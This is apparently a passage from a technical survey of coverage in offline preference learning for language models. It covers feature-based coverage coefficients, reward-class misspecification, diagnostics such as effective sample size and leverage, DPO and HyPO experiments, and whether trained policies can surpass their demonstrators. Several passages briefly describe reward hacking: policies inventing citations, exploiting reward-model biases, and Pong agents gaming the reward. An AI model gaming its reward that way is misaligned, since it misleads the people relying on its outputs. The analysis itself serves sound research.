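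This doesn't contradict Zhan and colleagues' bound, because Zhao and colleagues define the coefficient differently. They find the worst reward function separately for each response and average the results. A function that is wrong by 1 on a single good response has a mean squared error of 0.001 on the data, which gives a ratio of 1,000. Zhan and colleagues instead use one function for the comparator's whole average. A function that is wrong by 1 on all 50 good responses has a mean squared error of 0.05, which gives a ratio of 20.

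The definitions suit different algorithms. The method of Zhao and colleagues subtracts a penalty from each response's reward separately, while FREEHAND takes the worst case for a policy as a whole. For linear rewards, the response-by-response coefficient is at most the maximum ratio times the number of features, so their construction is close to the worst possible. Their upper bound on the data needed contains the product of $C$ and $D^2$, and they leave open whether any algorithm can avoid this product.

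Other guarantees also replace response ratios with features. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study DPO and similar methods under the assumption that a reward function's mean squared error on the comparator is at most a constant times its error on the data. This assumption holds if the maximum ratio is bounded, or if there is a bound on how much more the comparator's features vary in any direction than the data's. They note that the feature condition "can be much weaker". *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also measures coverage by feature variation, and its coefficient is at most the maximum ratio.

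A finite coefficient can still loosen one method's regret bound more than another's. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove a regret bound for a pessimistic method that, unlike FREEHAND, trains the policy in a single optimisation. Their bound grows with $D^2 + 1$, while FREEHAND's grows with $D$. The factor is therefore 5 instead of 2 for the proof with both good features, and 1,001 instead of 31.6 for the proof with the unfamiliar method.

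### When the reward class is wrong

A smaller reward class gives a smaller $D$, but it is also more likely to leave out the true reward function. Suppose judges like longer answers up to a point, and the true reward of an answer of $x$ hundred words is

$$r^*(x) = 2x - \tfrac{1}{4}x^2,$$

which is highest at 400 words. Half of the pairs compare answers of 100 and 200 words, and the other half compare answers of 200 and 300 words. The reference policy always writes 100 words and the comparator always writes 1,000.

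| Reward class | $D^2$ for the comparator | Contains the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of length | 81 | No |
| A weighted sum of length and length squared | 4,050 | Yes |
| Any function of length | Infinite | Yes |

The class with the best coverage produces the largest error. With unlimited labels, its fitted reward rises by about 0.99 per hundred words, so the comparator's fitted reward is 8.9 above the reference's, when its true reward is 6.75 below. Pessimism doesn't prevent this error, because as labels accumulate, the set of plausible reward functions shrinks around the wrong slope and the pessimistic learner becomes as confident as the greedy one. Adding length squared to the class fixes the problem, but reaching the same regret bound then requires 50 times as many labels.

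Poor coverage also amplifies small errors in how well the class can approximate the true reward. Suppose the class contains a function within 0.05 of the true reward on every response. A least-squares fit to unlimited data from the sampling policy can still misjudge the comparator's advantage by up to $0.1(D_\pi + 1)$. This bound is 0.3 when $D_\pi$ is 2 and about 3.3 when it is 31.6.

All of these feature-based guarantees assume realizability in some form. Agarwal and colleagues relax it to approximate realizability in an appendix. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, its results would gain an additive error term without realizability. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work the case where the reward class does not contain the true reward.

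Features can also mislead even when the class contains the true reward. Suppose that in every pair, one proof is both complete and formally written, and the other is neither. The labels then measure only the sum of the weights on completeness and formality. $D^2$ is 1 for a comparator that gives complete, formal proofs, but infinite for one that gives formal but incomplete proofs, since completeness might account for the whole sum.

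A reward model still has to divide the sum between the two weights. Engineers often penalise large weights during fitting, which here splits the sum equally. If the sum is 1, a proof with a missing step and three times the usual formality gets a fitted reward of 1.5, while a complete proof of ordinary formality gets 1. If the judge cares only about completeness, the true rewards are 0 and 1. One pair in a thousand that varies completeness alone would reduce $D^2$ for the formal but incomplete proofs from infinity to 1,001, and enough of these pairs would correct the fit.

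The engineers can detect this problem from the infinite coefficient only if their list of features includes completeness. If the list contains only formality, the two responses in every pair differ in that feature, and $D^2$ for the formal but incomplete proofs is 1.

The same thing happens when a feature changes its meaning. Suppose every citation in the preference data is real, and judges prefer answers with citations. A model trained to score highly may learn to invent citations. Answers with real and invented citations have the same value on the feature "cites a source", so $D^2$ is the same for both. No reward function based on that feature can score them differently, however many answers with real citations the judge sees.

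### Reward models that learn their own features

In the linear theory, the features are known and fixed before anyone collects a label. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT can also train the features while fitting the reward model, but they leave this out to simplify the analysis. Engineers can apply the linear formula to the last layer of a finished reward model, but this treats the features as known even though training adjusted them partly to fit the same labels. Different features might have fitted the labels equally well and ranked new responses differently. The general definition of $D_\pi$ allows for this by taking the supremum over every reward function the network could represent, but the inverse-covariance formula doesn't calculate that supremum.

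Experiments confirm that reward models trained on identical labels can judge new responses differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model adds a linear layer on top of the model's internal features, while an implicit one, as in DPO, uses the probabilities that the model gives to responses. Even when the two share their training data, loss function and starting model, the implicit one relies more on superficial cues from individual tokens. It often generalises worse when the wording of responses changes, and it often does worse even on responses like those in training. A reward model's ability to judge unseen responses therefore depends on how it computes rewards as well as on which responses the judges compared.

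The size of the reward model seems to matter too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, reports that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, better handle unfamiliar responses from the policy during training. Unfamiliar prompts still often made training unstable or even made it collapse, so the team took its prompts from the reward model's preference data. It also removed mathematics prompts because keeping them lowered performance on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by 2% in early experiments. These observations come from one training recipe, and they don't separate the effect of better features from other advantages of a larger model.

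Several studies treat the reward model's loss of accuracy during policy training as a shift between the responses it learned from and those it later scores. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives this shift its own term in an error bound, separate from the error due to a limited number of prompts and sampled responses. Sampling more responses from the current policy can reduce the sampling error but gives the reward model no new labels.

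Reweighting the labels already collected can correct part of the shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. In its experiments, without additional data, the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's responses, and training reached a higher final reward than standard RLHF. The paper also argues that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data.

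In the answer-length example, reweighting can help even though the class is wrong. Giving more weight to the comparisons between 200- and 300-word answers moves the fitted slope from 0.99 towards 0.75, the true gain over that range. The slope is then more accurate for a policy that has started to write 300-word answers. But no weighting of these pairs gives a negative slope, so reweighting can't reveal that 1,000-word answers are bad. It also can't help with responses the sampling policy never gives, since there are no examples of them to weight.

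*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses. It tests this on a task where the model must correctly comply with or refuse requests, which provides a true reward to check against. Adaptation sped up training and improved results on a held-out test set. This is evidence that a reward model can apply some of what it learned from old responses to new ones, though quality is much simpler in this task than in a mathematical proof.

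None of these results gives a value of $D$ for a neural reward model or shows that realizability holds. They do show that what a preference dataset covers depends on the reward class as well as the responses in the dataset. Offline learning is limited to responses whose rewards the data and the class together determine. For a linear class with the right features, these can include responses far from anything the sampling policy produces. With a neural network, engineers can't find this limit from the features alone, and a confident score on an unfamiliar response doesn't show whether the response falls within it.

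## Checking coverage in a real training run

Engineers can still gather evidence about coverage by calculating the log ratio for any response, which is its log probability under the trained policy minus its log probability under the reference policy. They can't calculate this ratio for the best policy, because they don't know which policy that is.

The trained policy's own ratios matter most when training is greedy, because they limit how far the fitted reward can overvalue the policy. A pessimistic guarantee depends instead on the comparator's ratios, so engineers need a stand-in for the comparator. They could use best-of-100 sampling from the reference policy, which has an average ratio of at most about 50. They could also use a stronger model if they can score its responses under both that model and the reference policy. If a different model supplied the preference data, the denominator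 should use that model's probabilities, which a commercial provider may not disclose.

### The distribution of log ratios

To check coverage, engineers need to compute log ratios for responses sampled from the trained policy. DPO training already computes them for the responses in the preference data, but those log ratios can look fine while the policy drifts toward other responses. Song and colleagues prove this with an example that has three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. Suppose the drift penalty is 0.05 and DPO's implied rewards for the first two responses are each too low by only 0.01. Their log ratios are then 0.2 below the ideal values, and the policy gives the third response 18% of the time.

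The average log ratio over those samples estimates the KL divergence, which gives a lower limit on the average ratio $C$ because $C$ is at least $e^{\text{KL}}$. Measured values are often very large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure from Bai and colleagues (2022) as showing an average ratio above $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, during RLHF training. If the figure instead shows an average log ratio of 25, the average ratio is still at least $e^{25}$.

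The maximum ratio can't be smaller than the average. Ignoring constants, a regret bound of $\sqrt{C^{\max}/n}$ is therefore at least 268 for a million comparisons, and bringing it down to 1 takes at least 72 billion. If rewards span a range of 1, regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for any comparator as far from the data as that trained policy. This doesn't show that the policy was bad, and a pessimistic learner would still have its guarantee against policies closer to the data.

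Ye and colleagues also consider using Gemma-7B-it, a Google model, to generate training data for the smaller Gemma-2B-it. On 15,000 prompts, they calculate an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models, which implies an average ratio of at least $10^{198}$. With the terms in their usual order, this divergence measures how badly the smaller model covers the larger one. How well the larger model's data cover the smaller model depends on the reverse divergence, which can be quite different.

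A sample of log ratios can also miss the responses that matter most. Suppose the trained policy gives a response one time in 10,000 and the reference gives it one time in a trillion. That response alone adds 10,000 to $C$, but a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it. A low average log ratio is therefore weak evidence of good coverage. A high average still strongly indicates that response coverage is poor.

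### Effective sample size

The effective sample size converts ratios into an amount of data. Each response in the dataset gets a weight $w_i$, the comparator's probability of giving it divided by the sampling policy's. The formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{C_\pi},$$

where $n$ is here the number of responses. The approximation holds when the dataset is large enough to include the comparator's rare responses in the right proportions.

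Suppose 1,000 sampled proofs include 500 copies of A, 499 of B and one of C, and a comparator produces A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time. Each copy of A then has weight 1.9, each copy of B has weight 0, and the single C has weight 50. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 4,305, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/4{,}305 \approx 232$. But only one of the 1,000 proofs is a C, so at most one label gives any information about C's reward.

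The effective sample size is even more misleading if C happens to be missing from the data, which has a 37% chance. With 500 copies each of A and B, it rises to 500. Engineers can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1. Here it is 0.95, and the 0.05 shortfall is the comparator's probability of giving C.

In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how much data reinforcement learning needs, Steier (2025) proposes a test that uses this quantity. The data pass if the effective sample size is at least 200, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and a measure of feature coverage is acceptable. The 1,000 proofs meet the first two conditions. Steier also caps large weights to stabilise the calculation, but this can hide poor coverage. In the example, a cap of 30 raises the effective sample size from 232 to 355 and ensures that the data always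 meet the 99th percentile condition.

The survey also gives rules of thumb for an estimated coverage coefficient. Steier considers coverage reasonable for pessimistic training when the coefficient is below 30. Between 30 and 100, Steier recommends checking the trained policy's estimated value before using the policy, and above 100, collecting more data or keeping the policy closer to the data. Steier gives no derivation or experiment to support these numbers. The survey calls the cut-offs in the 200-and-30 test "practical defaults", chosen to avoid common failures, and recommends stricter ones when more is at stake.

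No fixed threshold for $C$ suits every dataset, because regret bounds depend on $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, a coefficient of 25 passes the rule of thumb but gives an effective sample size of about 40, which fails Steier's own test. A coefficient of 1,000 gives an effective sample size of about 1,000 when there are a million responses, even though it fails the rule of thumb.

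For long responses, both rules are likely to reject almost any policy that has changed much. In the earlier 200-token example, $C$ is about 13,000, so an effective sample size of 200 would require 2.6 million responses. But many of those responses may differ only in wording, and labels on one could help a reward model score another.

### Feature leverage

Leverage takes these similarities into account. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be the difference in features between the two responses in one labelled pair. The leverage of a new feature difference $v$ is

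$$\tau(v) = v^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. If $v$ is the difference between the comparator's average features and the reference's, and $\lambda$ is negligible, then $\tau(v) = D_\pi^2/n$, with $n$ counting pairs. A stronger model's proofs can have low leverage even if the sampling policy would almost never write them word for word.

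Suppose that in 10 of 10,000 pairs, one proof uses an unfamiliar method and the other doesn't. A new proof that differs from the reference's only in this feature has a leverage of 0.1. If there were no such pairs, its leverage would be $1/\lambda$, a clear sign that the data doesn't cover this feature.

Steier's test instead calculates leverage for the data's own points and requires the 95th percentile to be at most 0.5. These scores sum to at most $d$, the number of features. If more than 5% of the $n$ pairs had scores above 0.5, the total would exceed $0.025n$, so no dataset can fail the test once $n$ is greater than $40d$. With 2,000 features, any dataset of more than 80,000 pairs passes, regardless of what the trained policy writes. A useful version of this check would score the policy's new responses against the old pairs.

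Like $D$, leverage depends on the feature list, so it can miss a problem such as invented citations. If the features come from a trained reward model, they also reflect what that model learned to ignore.

### Disagreement among reward models

Engineers can also train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, then compare how they score the trained policy's responses. Labels determine only differences in reward, so the comparison should use each model's score for a new response minus its score for a reference response to the same prompt. If the models disagree widely, the labels don't determine which response is better. This roughly approximates FREEHAND's search over all plausible reward functions, using perhaps five functions instead of the whole set.

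Agreement among reward models is harder to interpret, because they can all make the same mistake. When every complete proof in the data is also formally written, as in the earlier example, reward models that penalise large weights all overrate a very formal proof with a missing step. They agree exactly, although $D$ is infinite. In the answer-length example, reward models that are linear in length all prefer the 1,000-word answer. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states its conclusion that such groups of models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

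### The TL;DR experiment

None of these checks measures the true reward, so engineers also need to judge the responses directly. Huang and colleagues did this when they compared DPO with chi-squared preference optimization, which is proven to have low regret against well-covered comparators. They trained on about 93,000 comparisons from TL;DR, a dataset of posts with summaries. The reference policy was Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter language model already trained to write such summaries.

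For 512 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each trained model's summary against the one in the dataset, in random order. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, with the standard error over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Penalty $\beta$ | One epoch | Two epochs | Four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
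| DPO | 0.05 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| Chi-squared | 0.005 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |
| DPO | 0.005 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the weaker penalty, DPO's win rate falls from 14.7% after one epoch to 0.5% after four, or about three wins in 512, while the chi-squared method's stays between 50.6% and 52.8%. With the penalty at 0.05, the two methods are nearly equal after one epoch, which is the standard setting and the one where DPO does best. Both have declined by the fourth epoch, DPO by more. The chi-squared method therefore tolerates weak penalties and long training better than DPO, but its best summaries are not clearly better.

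The chi-squared method also kept a lower KL divergence from the reference at the same $\beta$. This fits the theory that DPO fails by moving to responses whose rewards the data don't determine. But every run used the same comparisons and reference policy, so the experiment varied how far training could move from the data but not how much the data covered. Repeated passes through the same labels can also cause ordinary overfitting, which would hurt DPO even on responses like those in the data.

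The comparison was also uneven, because Huang and colleagues searched over two extra parameters for their method at each $\beta$ that have no counterpart in DPO. One is an exponent $\alpha$, which changes the ratio $z$ in the method's formula to $z^\alpha$. Their listed settings seem to be values of $1+\alpha$. If so, all the runs at $\beta = 0.005$ used $\alpha = 1/4$, a weaker penalty than chi-squared. When rewards span a range of 1, this penalty allows ratios of up to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 200 for chi-squared and $e^{200}$ for DPO's penalty. The experiment therefore supports penalising extreme ratios more than KL does, but it tests the published theorem only indirectly. Huang and colleagues say that similar guarantees hold for the weaker penalties, with slower rates, but they don't write out the proof.

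DPO can also fail when coverage is good. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and unlimited comparisons, in which DPO lowers the expected true reward because its policy class can't represent the right rewards. Changing how often each pair appears can reverse the result, even though the data still cover every response.

### Controlling drift without new labels

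Song and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of drift. They compare DPO with HyPO, a hybrid method that trains on the same comparisons but also samples responses from the current policy to penalise KL divergence. They call this sampling "online", but it is still offline learning in the sense used here. HyPO collects no new labels, so any gain over DPO must come from using the existing ones differently.

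They also trained Pythia models on TL;DR for one epoch and used GPT-4 as the judge. The last column gives the lower bound on $C$ implied by the measured KL divergence.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence | Lower limit on $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | $3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | $6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 | $9 \times 10^{29}$ |
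| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |

HyPO drifts less than DPO and wins more often at both sizes. It also kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model closer to the reference over five epochs. But all four coefficients are far above Steier's limit of 100, and the larger HyPO model has the best win rate despite a higher coefficient than the smaller DPO model. Response coverage alone therefore doesn't predict which policy is better. HyPO won less often than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's separate reward model may generalise better.

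Sampling from the current policy can also make results worse. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows how fresh labels on such samples can improve coverage from round to round, but the labels must be reliable on the new responses. *CroCo* (2026) tested DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, using a fixed reward model to choose between responses. Offline DPO improved on the starting model by about 0.6 and held that gain. Online DPO, in which the reward model scored new responses throughout training, stayed within 0.2 of the start. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases.

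### Experiments that change what the data cover

Song and colleagues also ran two small simulations in which the data left out half of the possible responses. One had 100 responses with 16 features each, and every feature varied within the labelled half. The best response was in the unlabelled half, so its response coverage coefficient was infinite, but its feature coverage coefficient was finite. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made this response more likely during training, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely.

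In the other simulation, 500 responses had unrelated rewards, and DPO trained on 10,000 comparisons among half of them. The average probability of the unlabelled responses rose, although no label showed whether they were good. Together, the simulations support the view that feature coverage determines whether a policy can safely move beyond its data. But they differed in the number of responses and the range of rewards as well as in the features.

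For language models, the closest recent test is *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which varied the quality of the responses in the preference data. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones the same consistently improved DPO. Changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the chosen ones stayed the same. We would expect this if training can find good responses only when the data covers them. But improving the chosen responses also gives DPO better examples to imitate, so the result doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of quality.

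No experiment on a language model appears to have varied a coverage coefficient while holding everything else fixed. Such a test would use the same prompts, judge, reference policy and number of labels, and change only how often one known kind of good response appears in the pairs. If that kind of response became ten times as common, the regret bound against a policy that always gives it would shrink by a factor of about three under the worst-case theory.

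## Sampled responses are not the same as human demonstrations

The good responses in such a test could come from human writers or the model itself, because coverage depends only on how often they appear in the pairs the judge compares. This is easy to forget because the phrase "learning from human feedback" suggests that a model can't become better than the humans it learns from.

The coverage coefficient depends on which responses the preference pairs contain, but not on how well humans perform the task or how good the compared responses are on average, because it includes neither a human score nor a reward.

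### A guarantee above human performance

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers by human experts average 0.70. Two percent of the model's answers average 0.80 and the rest average 0.40, for an overall average of 0.41. The engineers draw 200,000 pairs of answers from the model, a judge labels them, and the experts contribute nothing to the data.

Take as the comparator a policy that gives only the good 2% of samples. It gives each one 50 times as often as the model does, so $C$ is 50. If the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions is 10, the penalty for coverage is, without constants,

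$$\sqrt{\frac{C \log M}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{50 \times 10}{200{,}000}} = 0.05.$$

A pessimistic learner's expected reward is then at least 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, which is above the experts' average. The engineers don't need to know in advance which samples are good, because the bound holds against all comparators at once. The judges must be able to recognise a better answer, even if they couldn't write one.

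Each of the other rows in the table changes one fact about the example.

| Case | Experts' average | Model's average | $C$ | Lower limit on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.70 | 0.41 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Better experts | 0.78 | 0.41 | 50 | 0.75 |
| The other 98% average 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Good samples are ten times rarer | 0.70 | 0.40 | 500 | 0.64 |

Better experts raise the standard the model has to beat, but they don't change the limit on what it can learn. Neither does lowering the quality of the ordinary samples. When the good samples become rarer, that limit falls below the experts' average, even though the model's own average barely changes.

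The simplified formula leaves out the factor $\kappa$ in FREEHAND's bound, and $\kappa$ is about 5 here. Including it would raise the penalty to 0.25 and lower the limit to 0.55. Getting back to 0.75 would take about 5.2 million comparisons. So the guarantee can exceed human performance, but this may take many more labels than in the example.

### Excellent demonstrations that nobody compared

Suppose the experts average 0.95, but the model gives answers like theirs only once in 10 million samples. The 200,000 pairs contain 400,000 responses, and there is a 96% chance that none resembles an expert's answer. A policy that writes as the experts do has a $C$ of at least 10 million. Its penalty is 22, on a scale where regret can't exceed 1. The lower limit of 0.75 from the model's own best samples still holds, but it is 0.20 below the experts' average.

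The engineers can still train the model to imitate the experts. Huang and colleagues note that the reference policy typically comes from supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of responses like those in the demonstrations. Human skill can affect coverage through this step, because if fine-tuning makes expert-like answers common among the model's samples, later comparisons will include them.

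Fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations doesn't always make its responses resemble them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) compares ways of training a summarisation model on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries did worse at every size than fine-tuning on summaries that a language model had revised in response to written feedback, even though the human summaries were generally better. After training on 1,000 examples of each kind, the model predicted new revised summaries much more accurately than new human ones, which suggests it had trouble learning to write as the humans did.

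In the same experiments, best-of-64 sampling with a reward model beat every fine-tuning method at all three sizes. Best-of-64 only chooses among responses that a model already gives, and the ratio of its response probabilities to that model's is at most about 32 on average. It could therefore do well without imitating any human summary.

Another option is to include the demonstrations in the pairs. If one response in ten comes from the experts, the sampling policy becomes a mixture of the model and the experts, and no response can be more than ten times as common under the experts as under the mixture. With $C = 10$, the penalty is 0.02 and the lower limit rises to 0.93. The coefficient for the model's own best 2% rises from 50 to at most 56, so they lose very little coverage. The expert answers had no effect on the guarantee as unlabelled demonstrations, but they now determine it because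 the judge has compared them with other responses.

### When copying the data works

A policy that copies its data perfectly earns the data's average reward, which is 0.41 in the original example. Always giving the most common response often does better, and Rashidinejad and colleagues found that this rule can beat pessimism when the best action makes up more than half of the data. But the rule can fail completely when the best action makes up less than half. If 40% of the data are the best action and 60% are a worse one, more data makes the rule more likely to pick the worse one, while the regret of a pessimistic learner still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

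Greedy learning, which chooses the action with the highest average observed reward, can fail even when nearly all of the data are good. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for every sample size of at least 500, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the data, yet greedy learning has an expected regret of nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in Jin and colleagues' example, this happens because an action that rarely appears in the data gets a high reward by chance.

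Copying also beat pessimism in a simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), in which a retailer learns to price perishable stock from a fixed log of past sales. Over 20 runs, a policy trained to copy the logged prices earned 96.8% of the best possible return. Three methods with safeguards against poorly covered actions earned about 92%, and a method without such safeguards earned 24.7%. Copying probably did well because the logged prices were close to the best ones, although a copied policy can also improve on its source by leaving out occasional mistakes.

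### Two survey statements about beating the data

A policy trained offline can outperform the policy that sampled its data. In the original example, the trained policy earns at least 0.75 and the sampling policy earns 0.41. Recent surveys sometimes treat the data's own performance as a ceiling on offline learning. Che writes that without further interaction "no algorithm can learn a policy that outperforms the behaviours present in the dataset", which is false in general if "behaviours" means the sampling policy.

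Che's statement applies to a narrower setting than its wording suggests. It concerns multi-step tasks where the learner's function class can represent every policy's expected return, but knowing one policy's return gives no information about another's. RLHF on single responses is different because the learner estimates the reward of each response, and every policy's value follows from the same rewards. Learning that proof A is better than proof B therefore shows that any policy can improve by giving A in place of B.

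Later in the tutorial, Che says more cautiously that the learned policy can't be guaranteed to outperform the best policy in the dataset. Che then sets the goal of bringing the learned policy's value within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the policy that collected the data. As written, this goal limits the difference in both directions, so a learned policy that improved on that policy by more than $\varepsilon$ would fail. The theorems that follow don't have this problem. One of them, due to Golowich and Moitra, bounds the regret against any policy in terms of how well the data cover it.

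"The best policy contained in the dataset" can also be a policy that nobody has followed. Suppose two people write all the responses in the pairs. One averages 0.9 on algebra and 0.5 on geometry, and the other does the reverse, so each averages 0.7 when the two subjects are equally common. A policy that imitates the stronger writer in each subject averages 0.9. Half of the responses to every prompt come from the stronger writer, so this policy's $C$ is at most 2. With the earlier settings, the penalty is 0.01 and the lower limit is 0.89, so the trained policy surpasses both writers even though every response is a human demonstration.

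Rawat's survey makes the stronger claim that when the data don't cover the optimal policy at all, so that its maximum ratio is infinite, "no algorithm can guarantee suboptimality better than the behavioral policy". The survey credits this to Rashidinejad and colleagues, but their lower bounds measure regret against the optimal policy, not against the policy that produced the data. Their guarantee for pessimism also applies to policies other than the optimal one.

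A prompt with three responses is enough for a counterexample. Responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The sampling policy gives $a$ and $b$ equally often and never gives $c$, so its average reward is 0.4 and the optimal policy's ratio is infinite. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 500 contain both $a$ and $b$, and the judge prefers $b$ in 60% of these. A majority vote picks $b$ in all but about four datasets in a million. The resulting policy earns 0.6, which is 0.2 more than the sampling policy but 0.3 less than the optimum.

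Rawat's claim is correct if it means that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on *every* problem of this kind. Suppose the sampling policy always gives $a$, and one of the two unseen responses is 0.2 better than $a$ and the other is 0.2 worse. No algorithm can then guarantee an improvement, by the earlier two-problem argument. The optimal policy's ratio is infinite here too, but this time the data don't cover any policy better than the sampling policy.

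Steier's more careful version of the limit is that if the data never reach a state that the optimal policy would visit, no algorithm can reliably improve on the data's policy in that region. Improvement is still possible everywhere else. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states the guarantee in terms of covered policies, without mentioning the data's performance. Even Steier's version assumes that data from other regions carry no information about the missing one. When a reward class correctly relates them, a learner can do better than every response in the data, as in the earlier example of a proof that both justifies its steps and defines its notation.

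### Experiments that went beyond demonstrations

Researchers trained systems that outperformed their demonstrators well before most of this theory existed. The experiments differ in when researchers collected the labels, which affects how much the results show about offline learning.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the offline setting. The aim was to train simulated robots to run as fast as possible, using only a ranking of poor attempts. The researchers first trained an agent with the true reward, saved about 100 versions of it along the way, and recorded one run from each. They kept only the worst runs, which for a robot called HalfCheetah meant the worst 9, 12 or 24. The demonstrations therefore came from partially trained agents, not people.

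A ranking of nine runs contains only 36 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the runs into 50-step excerpts. They drew 5,000 random pairs of excerpts and labelled the one from the higher-ranked run as better. They trained five neural networks as reward functions on these pairs, then trained a new agent on the networks' average score plus a standard penalty for effort, with no further labels. They report that the trained agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration across these tasks and a set of Atari games.

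Feature coverage can explain this result, but response coverage can't, because a slow agent almost never produces a fast run. If reward is proportional to speed and the paired runs typically differ by 1 unit of speed, a policy that is 5 units faster than the reference has a $D^2$ of only 25. But nothing guaranteed that reward would keep rising with speed. The method also wasn't pessimistic, since it averaged the five networks' scores instead of taking a worst case. The same kind of extrapolation fails in the answer-length example, where longer answers are better only up to 400 words.

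*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI experiment whose human demonstrations came from the TL;DR dataset, in which Reddit users summarise their own posts. OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The comparisons included summaries from the starting model, the current model and the original posters, so the data covered both human and model writing. OpenAI collected the labels in large batches and retrained its models between batches, so later comparisons could include summaries from improved models.

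Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters beat their summaries 43% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation training rewards a model for reproducing every demonstration, including the bad ones. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, which helped it, but after a correction for length it still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time. Labellers gave the top score of 7 to 45% of its summaries, 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size.

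Most Reddit users aren't expert summarisers, so this experiment doesn't show that the models surpassed experts. The labellers did seem to judge quality consistently. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The models' advantage didn't extend to news articles, which weren't part of the training comparisons. Their summaries of those articles only came close to the human-written ones.

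People can even use comparisons to teach a behaviour that nobody has demonstrated and that they would struggle to perform themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate this by controlling the robot's joints directly. The evidence of success is a video, and there was no human score to compare it with.

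Christiano and colleagues taught a robot to backflip by collecting new comparisons as it improved, so their result isn't evidence that offline learning can do the same. The first clips came from an untrained robot and would contain hardly anything like a backflip. On other robot tasks and Atari games, they also tested using only comparisons from the beginning of training, with labels computed from the true reward. The learned reward function captured only part of the true one, and performance was poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they kept repeating the same long rally.

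## Widening coverage by collecting new comparisons

The Pong agents learned only from comparisons of early play. Engineers whose data don't cover the target policy can collect more comparisons, and they have several ways to choose what the judge sees next. In the table, $C$ measures how poorly the starting model covers the target policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the engineers will accept. The table's counts leave out all other factors.

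| Option | Comparisons needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sample more from the starting model | $C/\varepsilon^2$ | Rare responses stay rare |
| Sample from the updated policy and label again | $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, if $C$ is large | The first batch must already contain the rare responses |
| Explore deliberately | Need not grow with $C$ | Takes about $C$ draws from the model, or a hard optimisation |
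| Design the comparisons in advance | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Requires the features of every possible response |

### How each round improves the next

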